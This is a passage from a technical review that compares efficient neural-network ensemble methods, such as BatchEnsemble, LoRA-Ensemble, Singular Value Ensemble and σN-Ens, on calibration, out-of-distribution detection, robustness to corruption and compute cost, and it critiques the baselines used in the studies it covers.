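A high score requires ensemble members to agree on familiar parts and disagree on unknown ones. For example, the score is 0.46 when d_in = 0.02 and d_out = 0.30. Deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble scored highest, MIMO slightly lower and snapshot ensembles lowest. Most snapshots made nearly the same predictions, and only a few early ones differed much. The ranking did not change when Thuy and Benoit weighted either kind of image four times as heavily as the other.

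BatchEnsemble probably benefited from this setting. It was initialized with random signs, which gave the most diverse members in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's CIFAR-10 tests. Its eight members also added about 10% to the small network's parameters, compared with less than 1% in Zamyatin and colleagues' ResNet. MIMO had to fit three members into a network with very little spare capacity. The study did not test known parts under new lighting or from new angles, the shift closest to corruption.

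### Unknown classes in photographs

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran a larger test of unknown classes with ordinary photographs. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 20 epochs on ImageNet. All ensembles had ten members, and results are averaged over three runs. Members of the sub-ensemble shared everything except the last linear layer.

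For each dataset, the first column below measures selective prediction on ordinary images. The model rejects its most uncertain predictions step by step, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. The other columns give the AUROC for unknown classes that are similar to the known ones (near) or clearly different (far):

| Method | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
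|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.994 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.902 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.993 | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

BatchEnsemble kept about 10% of the deep ensemble's gain on near classes for CIFAR-10, and did worse than the single network on far ones. On ImageNet, it did worse than the single network in all three columns. Its starting values may be part of the reason. Hofman and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.1 for ImageNet, so the ImageNet members started out almost identical. Random signs would have made them more different, but would probably also have disrupted the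 trained ResNet-50's features.

The sub-ensemble could not distinguish unknown classes from CIFAR-10 at all. With the shared layers fixed, training a linear output layer is a convex problem, so the ten copies tend towards the same solution and their differences carry little information. Valdenegro-Toro's sub-ensembles did much better on unfamiliar images, but they copied more layers and used the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score.

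Hofman and colleagues detected unknown classes by epistemic uncertainty, which the ensembles estimate from differences between their members. A single network has no members to compare, so its score must measure something else, and an ensemble with a lower AUROC doesn't necessarily make worse predictions. The selective prediction results are easier to compare because the ensembles and the single network can all use the total uncertainty of their final prediction. BatchEnsemble and the sub-ensemble also did worse than the single network in selective prediction on ImageNet.

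Hofman and colleagues also show how much the choice of uncertainty score can change a result when the ensemble members stay the same. For each class, their credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability given by any of the deep ensemble's ten networks. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within these limits. This raised the AUROC on far classes for CIFAR-10 from 0.928 to 0.952, a larger gain than the deep ensemble had achieved over the single network.

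Another score counts only differences in the class that members predict, not in their probabilities. With this score, BatchEnsemble's AUROC on the four unfamiliar ImageNet sets fell to between 0.52 and 0.55, close to guessing, while the deep ensemble still reached 0.66 to 0.78. BatchEnsemble's members evidently almost always chose the same class.

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* gives another reason to treat corrupted images and unknown classes separately. Its ensemble members share all weights except those in the normalisation and output layers. The paper reports that the ensemble remained well calibrated on corrupted images but was less good at detecting unknown classes. It attributes the weaker detection to the members differing only in how they weight the same features.

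### Which rankings hold?

The deep ensemble ranks most consistently. It had the lowest NLL in all three columns of the first table, in the severity 5 test of Zamyatin and colleagues, and on the industrial parts, and it was the best method for selective prediction in the table from Hofman and colleagues. The ranking by ECE is less stable. MIMO's ECE was lower than the deep ensemble's on CIFAR-100-C but twice as high on ImageNet-C, and in earlier sections SWAG and a large packed ensemble also had a lower ECE than the deep ensemble under shift.

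The ranking of MIMO and BatchEnsemble differs between studies. MIMO had the better NLL in all three tests of Havasi and colleagues, but BatchEnsemble did much better on Thuy and Benoit's industrial parts. Network size may explain the difference, because MIMO needs spare capacity and the ResNet-28-10 of Havasi and colleagues has about 450 times as many parameters as Thuy and Benoit's LeNet-5. Software is an unlikely explanation, since both studies built on the library of Nado and colleagues.

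Even within the first table, the order depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10-C, BatchEnsemble was more accurate than MIMO but had a worse NLL and ECE. BatchEnsemble's retained share of the NLL gain also varies widely between studies:

| Study | Network | Test images | BatchEnsemble, retained share of NLL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havasi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 10% |
| Havasi and colleagues | ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10-C | 13% |
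| Zamyatin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 22% |
| Havasi and colleagues | ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100-C | 49% |
| Thuy and Benoit | LeNet-5 | familiar industrial parts | 89% |

The highest share comes from images without any shift, so it is not direct evidence of robustness. But BatchEnsemble did well on unknown parts and on the shifted tables of Blørstad and colleagues, which suggests that it can keep much of the benefit under shift when the network is small. The results on corrupted photographs do not support the same conclusion for large convolutional networks, where BatchEnsemble kept less than half of the NLL gain in every test.

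Snapshot ensembles did worse than the deep ensemble on the industrial parts, and also on ordinary ImageNet images when both had the same number of members. Packed ensembles are harder to judge because the comparisons by Havasi and colleagues, Thuy and Benoit, and Hofman and colleagues do not include them. The evidence for their lead over other cheap methods comes mainly from tests by Laurent and colleagues, who developed packed ensembles.

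## Do shared-weight ensembles work on large pretrained models?

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights. People now often fine-tune a pretrained model instead, taking one that has already learned from a very large dataset and training it a little further on a smaller dataset for their own task. Every member of an ensemble then starts from the same pretrained weights, so the members no longer have the different random starting weights that caused much of the difference between members in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

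One can still fine-tune several full copies of the pretrained model separately. The copies differ only because of their new output layers and the randomness in training. Papers usually call this a deep ensemble too, although its members are less independent than networks trained from scratch. It also needs a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, sixteen copies of a 7-billion-weight language model take up 224 gigabytes.

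### What belongs to each member

Cheap ensembles of pretrained models store the shared weights once and give each member a small part of its own. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large models. If a layer multiplies its input by the pretrained matrix W₀, member i uses

$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i$$

where A_i turns the m inputs into r numbers and B_i turns these into n outputs. The rank r is small, so the two matrices have few entries. In the usual form of LoRA, B_i starts at zero and A_i at random values. Each member then begins as an exact copy of the pretrained layer, but the different A_i lead to different updates. BatchEnsemble multiplies the shared weights instead of adding to them, so starting values that separate its members also disturb what the model has learned.

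Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, split each pretrained matrix into directions and strengths:

$$W_0=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad W_i=\sum_k \sigma_{i,k}\,u_kv_k^{\top}$$

All members share the directions u_k and v_k, but each has its own strengths σ_{i,k}, called singular values. Suppose W₀ scales one direction by 3 and another by 1. A member may scale them by 3.2 and 0.7 instead, but it cannot change the directions. Each member's singular values start at random, about 1% away from the pretrained ones.

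A third group of methods leaves the matrices alone and changes the features they produce. *FiLM* (2017) introduced a layer that scales and shifts each feature, at a cost of two parameters per feature. Turkoglu, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *FiLM-Ensemble*, give each member its own scales γ_i and shifts β_i for the normalised features F:

$$F_i=\gamma_i\circ F+\beta_i$$

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* proposes σN-Ens, which drops the members' separate shifts and passes each scale through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. A scale near 1 means the member relies heavily on that feature.

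For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, leaving out the output layers, each member needs this many parameters:

| Method | Parameters per member | Layer of 768 by 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | mn | 589,824 |
| LoRA-Ensemble, rank 8 | r(m + n) | 12,288 |
| BatchEnsemble | m + n | 1,536 |
| Singular Value Ensemble, with biases | min(m, n) + n | 1,536 |
| FiLM-Ensemble | 2n | 1,536 |
| σN-Ens | n | 768 |

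The figure for Singular Value Ensemble is based on storing W₀ and recomputing its directions when loading the model, which takes a few seconds for a small language model. For a square matrix, storing the directions instead would take twice as many numbers as storing W₀.

LoRA-Ensemble and Singular Value Ensemble freeze the shared weights during training. As long as each member also has its own output layer and loss, it learns what it would have learned alone. Both methods are therefore ordinary ensembles of networks fine-tuned by training only a few weights, with the shared weights stored once. Comparing them with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned copies tests the fine-tuning method as well as the ensemble. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a single network fine-tuned in the same way.

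### FiLM-Ensemble, trained from scratch

Turkoglu and colleagues trained both FiLM-Ensemble and deep ensembles from random weights. With four members on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, FiLM-Ensemble raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 79.4%, while the deep ensemble reached 81.6%. With ResNet-34, FiLM-Ensemble raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.2%, and the deep ensemble reached 82.0%. FiLM-Ensemble therefore achieved 39% and 33% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network, but its ECE was as low as the deep ensemble's or slightly lower.

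On CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, a convolutional network, the members of Turkoglu and colleagues' ensemble disagreed on 6.9% to 9.2% of the images, depending on the size of the ensemble, compared with 6.8% for a deep ensemble of separate networks. The starting values of the scales probably contribute to this disagreement. Turkoglu and colleagues draw each scale from a range centred on zero, so about half start out negative, much like the random signs that made BatchEnsemble's members differ in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's tests.

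The same starting values make the method hard to use on a pretrained model, because reversing half of its features would destroy much of what it has learned. Turkoglu and colleagues left pretrained models for later work and warned that similar starting weights might make members too alike. Their main tests measured calibration only on data like the training set. In a medical test, they trained on retinal photographs from one collection and checked whether uncertainty rose on those from another. With 16 members, FiLM-Ensemble's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the deep ensemble and 0.68 for a single network. They did not measure calibration on the new photographs.

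### LoRA-Ensemble and its weak baseline

Mühlematter and colleagues tested LoRA-Ensemble on Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to relate them to one another. They changed only the attention matrices. The ensembles had 16 members, and the baseline was a fine-tuned ensemble of full copies. Besides CIFAR-100, they used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs. These are the results on ordinary test images, averaged over five runs and given as accuracy in per cent, NLL and ECE:

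| Method | CIFAR-100 | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, all weights fine-tuned | 76.6 / 1.181 / 0.145 | 84.1 / 1.138 / 0.139 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6 / 0.671 / 0.014 | 83.2 / 0.569 / 0.085 |
| BatchEnsemble | 68.8 / 1.093 / 0.102 | 76.8 / 0.651 / 0.064 |
| Fine-tuned ensemble | 79.8 / 0.745 / 0.100 | 85.8 / 0.536 / 0.105 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5 / 0.587 / 0.035 | 88.0 / 0.342 / 0.037 |

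LoRA-Ensemble beat the fine-tuned ensemble on every measure, and its retained share of the NLL gain on CIFAR-100 was 136%. A single LoRA network already achieved 117%, so most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 comes from training fewer weights, probably because full fine-tuning overfits. Averaging 16 LoRA networks worsened the ECE from 0.014 to 0.035 because the ensemble was underconfident. Mühlematter and colleagues report that temperature scaling corrects this.

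Averaging helped more on HAM10000, where it raised the accuracy of the LoRA members by 4.8 points and that of the full copies by 1.7 points. The LoRA members also disagreed more often on the test images than the full copies, which stayed close to their pretrained weights. These results are for familiar data, and some test images may even show lesions that also appear in the training data, because Mühlematter and colleagues split the photographs at random without grouping them by patient or lesion.

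Other results also suggest that the baseline is weak. On HAM10000, a snapshot ensemble had an NLL of 0.431, better than the fine-tuned ensemble's 0.536. On CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble's reported Brier score of 1.614 is impossible given its accuracy of 77.0%. A correct prediction adds at most 1 to this score and a wrong one at most 2, so the average cannot exceed 1.23 at that accuracy. Some of the values for rival methods must therefore be wrong.

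With four members on iNaturalist, a much larger set of photographs from 5,089 species, the fine-tuned ensemble was about as accurate as LoRA-Ensemble (49.6% against 49.3%). Its ECE was much higher (0.199 against 0.045), but a single LoRA network also had a lower ECE (0.096) than the fine-tuned ensemble.

Mühlematter and colleagues report that LoRA-Ensemble kept its lead in accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as corruption severity increased. They also tested whether models trained on CIFAR-100 could detect images of house numbers as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 0.764 for the single network, 0.748 for the fine-tuned ensemble, 0.859 for one LoRA network and 0.899 for LoRA-Ensemble. Here too, most of the lead comes from LoRA fine-tuning and the rest from averaging.

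### Singular values on small datasets

The 2026 study of Singular Value Ensemble mostly used small datasets. Its vision tests had four members and a small ViT from the DINO family, which learns from images without labels. The fine-tuned ensemble again consisted of full copies that started from the same weights. These are the NLLs on ordinary test images, where "single, singular values" is one network in which only the singular values and similar small parts were free to change:

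| Dataset | Single, all weights | Single, singular values | Fine-tuned ensemble | LoRA-Ensemble | Singular Value Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| DTD (textures) | 1.56 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Singular Value Ensemble had a lower NLL than the fine-tuned ensemble on all four datasets, but on three of them a single network with free singular values was at least as good as the fine-tuned ensemble. On the texture dataset, it reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the fine-tuned ensemble.

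A gap of 13 points suggests that the full copies trained badly. They had only 40 training images per class and trained for ten epochs with a tenth of the learning rate used for Singular Value Ensemble. On Oxford Pets, training ended after about 200 steps of 16 images each, less than one pass through the data. This is a test of limited resources, as the study says, but it does not show how good a well-trained ensemble would be.

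CIFAR-100 gives the fairest comparison of the four, because it has 50,000 training images. Singular Value Ensemble and the fine-tuned ensemble had almost the same accuracy there, 85.6% and 85.4%. However, the members of Singular Value Ensemble may not differ much from one another. In one further run on CIFAR-100, their average epistemic uncertainty was 0.007, compared with 0.110 for the fine-tuned ensemble.

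If an ensemble is well calibrated and its members differ only a little, averaging lowers the NLL by roughly the epistemic uncertainty. The fine-tuned ensemble's epistemic uncertainty of 0.110 is close to its improvement in NLL over one network, from 0.65 to 0.50. For Singular Value Ensemble, the epistemic uncertainty of 0.007 is far too small to explain the improvement from 0.57 to 0.47. Most of that improvement probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the single network was trained.

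Small differences can still help identify unfamiliar images. The epistemic uncertainty of Singular Value Ensemble rose from 0.007 on CIFAR-100 images to 0.026 on CIFAR-10 images, whose classes it had not learned. Using this uncertainty to detect the CIFAR-10 images gave an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.825 for the fine-tuned ensemble. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so small values do not lower it.

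The starting values had a clear effect on Flowers102:

| Random change to the singular values at the start | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 0.379 | 0.000 |
| 0.1% | 94.6 | 0.203 | 0.039 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 0.201 | 0.039 |
| 5% | 91.8 | 0.288 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 76.3 | 0.956 | 0.106 |

Without a random change, all members stayed identical. A change of 0.1% was enough to separate them, just as tiny rounding differences were enough to separate packed members. Larger changes made the members differ more but damaged the pretrained model. When the weights were random instead of pretrained, Singular Value Ensemble performed worst of all the methods because there were no useful directions to share.

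The study tested distribution shift on CIFAR-100-C and published the results as plots. They show that Singular Value Ensemble was about as accurate as other efficient ensembles and better calibrated than the fine-tuned ensemble, especially at high corruption severity. These results, too, should be read cautiously because the baseline was weak.

### Choosing how much the members differ

LoRA-Ensemble, Singular Value Ensemble and FiLM-Ensemble set the members apart at the start and let training decide how different they become. σN-Ens adds a penalty that keeps pushing them apart. For each feature, it compares the scales s₁ to s_M that the M members give it:

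$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{s_j/\tau}},\qquad \text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln p_i$$

The sum of logarithms is largest when all members use the feature equally and falls when some rely on it more than others. The temperature τ controls how strongly the penalty rewards such differences. If two members have equal scales, the sum is −1.386. With scales of 0.9 and 0.5, it is −4.036 for τ = 0.1 and −1.426 for τ = 1. The penalty therefore pushes each feature to be used mainly by a few members when τ is low, but lets the members share it when τ is high.

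The penalty exerts no push when all members have equal scales, so it cannot separate identical members by itself. σN-Ens therefore gives each member a new, random output layer. It also rescales the pretrained features to keep the model's features unchanged when fine-tuning begins.

Lowering the temperature makes the members' scales and predictions differ more. The absolute correlation between these two differences was at least 0.83 for three networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Accuracy and calibration were best at intermediate temperatures, because members that lose too many features make more mistakes individually. But the effect of temperature can be small. Four-member ResNet-50 ensembles had 80.8% accuracy at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, with ECEs of 0.016 and 0.022, respectively.

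The penalty's contribution is less clear. On ResNet-50, accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 80.9% across a thousandfold change in the penalty's weight λ. The paper concludes that λ needs no tuning, but the random starting scales alone might have been enough, since the weakest penalty did as well as the strongest and no run in the series omitted the penalty.

Sharing features helped as ensembles grew. With 16 members on CIFAR-100, σN-Ens reached 81.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.016. A packed ResNet-50 dropped to 74.9% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.119, because each member had too little width left.

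### Four methods with one training recipe

The most useful test on pretrained models also comes from the σN-Ens paper. It fine-tuned a ViT with about 86 million weights using the same basic recipe for every method, four members and three runs. The baseline was again an ensemble of full copies fine-tuned from the same weights. The cells give accuracy in per cent, NLL and ECE, and the corrupted sets are at severity 5:

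| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82.1 / 0.671 / 0.041 | 39.9 / 3.190 / 0.096 | 92.8 / 0.317 / 0.042 | 61.3 / 2.195 / 0.236 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 83.3 / 0.666 / 0.061 | 46.0 / 2.717 / 0.047 | 92.1 / 0.336 / 0.079 | 59.4 / 1.757 / 0.034 |
| σN-Ens | 82.3 / 0.655 / 0.011 | 41.5 / 3.015 / 0.017 | 93.1 / 0.247 / 0.015 | 61.1 / 1.800 / 0.127 |
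| Fine-tuned ensemble | 83.7 / 0.593 / 0.013 | 43.9 / 2.833 / 0.009 | 93.1 / 0.261 / 0.029 | 62.8 / 1.861 / 0.171 |

The single network reaches 92.8% on CIFAR-100 here, compared with 76.6% in Mühlematter and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different pretrained weights, but this baseline is clearly stronger, and LoRA-Ensemble no longer beats the fine-tuned ensemble on ordinary images. Its lead in the earlier tests therefore depends on the baseline.

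σN-Ens and LoRA-Ensemble both do better under corruption. Averaged over all five severities, σN-Ens retains 44% of the NLL gain on ImageNet-C and 113% on CIFAR-100-C, while LoRA-Ensemble retains 111% and 95%, respectively. LoRA-Ensemble is also the most accurate method on ImageNet-C, perhaps because its frozen weights preserve more of what the model learned about varied images in pretraining.

LoRA-Ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-100-C fell from 0.077 at severity 1 to 0.034 at severity 5, although corruption normally makes calibration worse. This would happen if the ensemble was already underconfident on ordinary images and its accuracy fell towards its confidence as corruption increased. The low ECE at severity 5 would then not be evidence that its members were good at recognising corrupted images.

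On ordinary ImageNet images, LoRA-Ensemble's ECE has a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.092 over the three runs. A spread that large requires one run with an ECE of about 0.17 and two near 0.01. The recipe evidently did not suit the method reliably, and the LoRA-Ensemble paper uses other settings and 16 members. σN-Ens had a tuning advantage because it used a different τ for each dataset. The comparison also lacks a temperature-scaled single network, which might have matched some of the improvement in ECE.

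On unknown classes similar to those in ImageNet, σN-Ens had an AUROC of 0.780, below the single network's 0.790. The fine-tuned ensemble reached 0.802 and LoRA-Ensemble 0.809.

The paper's results for networks trained from scratch are harder to trust. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, σN-Ens with ResNet-28-10 had an NLL of 1.992 and the deep ensemble 2.501. With ResNet-50, the deep ensemble was slightly better, at 3.280 against 3.334. The ResNet-28-10 baselines look inconsistent. The deep ensemble's ECE falls from 0.229 on ordinary images to 0.056 at severity 1, while its accuracy falls by only 6.7 points, too little to explain the change in ECE. The results on ordinary images were copied from Laurent and colleagues, so those on corrupted images probably come from another ensemble. The packed ensemble's accuracy drops by 17 points at severity 1, which also suggests a different or badly trained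 model.

### BatchEnsemble in vision transformers

BatchEnsemble has done poorly on pretrained models more than once. In Mühlematter and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, it was almost eight percentage points less accurate than the single network. In the Singular Value Ensemble study, it improved on the single network on Flowers102, CIFAR-100 and the textures dataset, but on Oxford Pets its accuracy was 70.5%, against 81.4% for the single network, and its ECE was 0.487. These results and its weak ImageNet results in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark suggest that BatchEnsemble needs carefully chosen starting values and enough training to recover from their effects.

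### Language models and mixtures of experts

Tests on language models have mostly used ordinary test data. One common task is SST-2, in which a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. With eight members and BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, the 2026 study by Turkoglu and colleagues found these results:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
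|---|---|---|---|
| Single, all weights | 92.5 | 0.35 | 0.064 |
| Single, singular values | 91.5 | 0.24 | 0.040 |
| Fine-tuned ensemble | 93.2 | 0.23 | 0.047 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 92.7 | 0.21 | 0.038 |
| Singular Value Ensemble | 92.0 | 0.21 | 0.028 |

The test set has only 872 sentences, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.9 points and the ranking by accuracy means little. The single network with free singular values again achieves most of the improvement in NLL. In the σN-Ens paper's test on the same task, with three members, σN-Ens had an NLL of 0.23 and the fine-tuned ensemble 0.24. σN-Ens also detected unfamiliar text in that test about as well as the fine-tuned ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.748.

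The largest model in these studies is LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion weights. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Singular Value Ensemble reached 85.8% accuracy, an NLL of 0.43 and an ECE of 0.038. The deep ensemble had the same accuracy but a worse NLL (0.83) and ECE (0.099). However, Singular Value Ensemble had 16 members while the deep ensemble had three, and Turkoglu and colleagues took the deep ensemble's results from another paper.

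With two members, Singular Value Ensemble had an NLL of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.085, only slightly better than the deep ensemble of three. With four members, the NLL fell to 0.47 and the ECE to 0.058. Chance probably affects these values, since the NLL was slightly lower with one member (0.77) than with two, and rose to 0.50 with eight. The questions came from the same source as the training data, so the test does not measure whether the calibration would hold under distribution shift.

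In mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large language models, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The layer combines the experts' outputs before passing them on, so the model makes only one prediction and the experts are not ensemble members. Each ensemble member could still have its own LoRA matrices in the attention layers, but all members would share the same experts. Mühlematter and colleagues leave open how well LoRA-Ensemble would work on such models.

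## What do these methods save, and what else would the same budget buy?

Storing a pretrained model's shared weights once saves memory, but each member still needs its own pass through the model. Some methods that train networks from scratch have the same limitation, so an ensemble with few parameters can still be slow to train or run. The same budget could also go to several narrower networks or one larger one, so cheap ensembles have to be compared with those too.

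### Prediction time

Havasi and colleagues timed their methods on one core of a TPU, a chip that Google designed for neural networks. They also timed a thin ensemble of four networks, each with half the usual number of filters. The times per image were:

| Method | ResNet-28-10, CIFAR (ms) | ResNet-50, ImageNet (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.632 | 0.640 |
| MIMO | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| Thin ensemble | 0.823 | – |
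| TreeNet | 0.961 | 0.848 |
| Single network, twice the filters | – | 1.674 |
| BatchEnsemble | 2.552 | 2.592 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.536 | 2.624 |

MIMO matched a single network in speed, and BatchEnsemble only matched the deep ensemble. But Wen and colleagues report that a four-member BatchEnsemble predicts three times as fast as four separate networks.

The difference probably comes from how busy the hardware was. Suppose a chip takes the same time for any batch of up to 512 images. If 128 images are waiting, a deep ensemble of four makes four passes, each using a quarter of the chip's capacity. BatchEnsemble processes four copies of the batch together in one pass. If 512 images are waiting, the deep ensemble still makes four passes, but BatchEnsemble now has 2,048 images to process and needs four passes too.

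In Havasi and colleagues' measurements, BatchEnsemble took 4.0 times as long as one network, which suggests that one network's images already used the core's full capacity. BatchEnsemble can therefore save time on a device that handles a few images at a time, but it saves little on a server that processes them in bulk. Repeating the batch also multiplies the memory needed for intermediate results, which the parameter count doesn't include.

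### Training time

Zamyatin and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 models on a single graphics card and gave every image to every BatchEnsemble member:

| Method | Parameters (million) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 |
| Dropout | 11.17 | 18 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 11.22 | 61 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 44.71 | 75 |

BatchEnsemble needed 75% less storage than the deep ensemble but only 19% less training time. Training the single network four times would take 60 minutes, so BatchEnsemble's shared weights did not reduce the work of training. Dropout took three minutes longer to train than the single network, and in the same study it kept more of the deep ensemble's NLL gain under shift than BatchEnsemble did.

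Training BatchEnsemble takes less computation when each batch is split among the members. Wen and colleagues trained it this way for 50% longer than a single network, which took about 1.5 times the computation of that network, while a deep ensemble of four takes four times the computation of one network. They write that a batch four times as large gives the same performance without the extra epochs, but each step then takes four times the computation.

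They also report that a large transformer with four BatchEnsemble members converged roughly 1.5 times as fast as the single model when trained to translate English to German. The final translations were no better by BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

MIMO predicts quickly but takes much more computation to train than a single network. On CIFAR, it trains for 250 epochs with each image appearing four times in a batch, which is equivalent to 1,000 ordinary epochs. The deep ensemble's four members take 800 epochs together, and the single network takes 200. On ImageNet, the equivalent figures are 300 for MIMO, 360 for the deep ensemble and 90 for the single network. Havasi and colleagues describe the computation needed to train MIMO as comparable to that for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble. MIMO therefore makes most sense for a model that someone trains once and uses many times.

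### Four narrow networks for the price of one

As with packed ensembles, halving a network's width leaves about a quarter of its weights and multiplications, so k networks with 1/√k of the full width together cost about as much as one full network. The thin ensemble of Havasi and colleagues follows this rule with k = 4. On corrupted images it did better than the more elaborate methods in their comparison:

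| Test set | Single, NLL | Thin, NLL | Deep, NLL | Retained share, NLL | Retained share, ECE | Retained share, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 1.050 | 0.840 | 0.810 | 88% | 97% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 2.700 | 2.190 | 2.270 | 119% | 127% | 85% |

MIMO, the best of the other cheap methods by NLL, kept 51% and 97% of the NLL gain. The thin ensemble also had lower ECE than MIMO on both sets and was at least as accurate. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, MIMO was slightly more accurate, at 82.0% against 81.5%.

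The thin ensemble has about as many weights and needs about as many multiplications as one network, but it took 30% longer to predict. One plausible reason is that four half-width networks have twice as many channels in total, so the chip has to move more intermediate results. Havasi and colleagues do not give the thin ensemble's training schedule. If each member trained for 200 epochs, like the members of the deep ensemble, training the thin ensemble took about as much computation as training one ordinary network, and a fifth as much as training MIMO.

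They did not test a thin ensemble on ImageNet, where the result could be quite different because four half-width copies might each be too weak. ResNet-50 had too little capacity there for two independent MIMO members, and Laurent and colleagues had to give their packed ResNet-50 more than twice the usual number of weights.

The result also seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' equal-memory test, in which BatchEnsemble was more accurate than four small networks. But those networks were shallower rather than narrower, with 14 layers instead of 32, so they also used less than half of BatchEnsemble's computation per prediction. The test used only ordinary images.

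### Splitting a parameter budget

Two studies from 2020 examined such splits more systematically. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared one wide network with ensembles of narrower networks with the same total parameter count. On CIFAR-100, one ResNet-28-10 reached 80.6% accuracy, while sixteen narrower networks, each about a quarter of the full width by the rule above, reached 82.52%.

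Chirkova and colleagues found this advantage on several datasets and architectures, but only when the budget was large enough. With a small budget, the members become too weak for averaging to make up the loss. Standard networks at their usual sizes were already large enough for a split to help.

*On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) repeats the comparison using NLL after temperature scaling, so lower confidence alone cannot explain the ensemble's advantage. More than one network worked best at every budget in its main comparison, and at some budgets below the standard size. Splitting the budget into a fairly small number of networks made training and prediction only moderately slower than with one wide network, which agrees with the 30% Havasi and colleagues measured.

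These comparisons match parameter counts but do not test corrupted images. Laurent and colleagues later tested a packed ResNet-50x4 under shift. It had about as many weights as the single network, and on ImageNet-R it clearly improved the NLL but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The evidence so far suggests that splitting a large network improves predicted probabilities under shift more reliably than it improves accuracy.

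### One larger network instead

The budget could also go into a bigger single network. In Havasi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a ResNet-50 with twice as many filters took 64% of the deep ensemble's prediction time. On corrupted images it was more accurate than the deep ensemble, but its NLL was worse and its ECE was almost three times as high.

Abe and colleagues argue that a suitable larger network can reproduce the benefits of a deep ensemble under shift. They accept that an ensemble improves on its own members, but they dispute the common explanation that it is robust because its members disagree more on unfamiliar data. If that explanation were right, an ensemble would have a protection that no single network can have.

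To test this explanation, they split an ensemble's uncertainty into the differences between members and the members' own uncertainty. With p_{m,c} for the probability that member m gives to class c, the split is

$$1-\sum_c \bar p_c^{\,2}=\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\left[p_{m,c}\right]+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-\sum_c p_{m,c}^{2}\right)$$

If one member gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. The variance between their predictions adds 0.32, for a total of 0.50.

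Members differ more on shifted images, but they are also less certain individually, and uncertain members tend to differ more on any kind of data. Abe and colleagues therefore compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The variance across members was nearly the same on both kinds of images, differing by about 1% in their main examples. A few combinations of network and artificial corruption showed larger differences, but without a consistent pattern.

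The test can detect extra disagreement where it exists. Abe and colleagues applied it to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can be calculated exactly, and found much higher variance away from the training data, even at the same level of noise. Deep ensembles did not show this difference.

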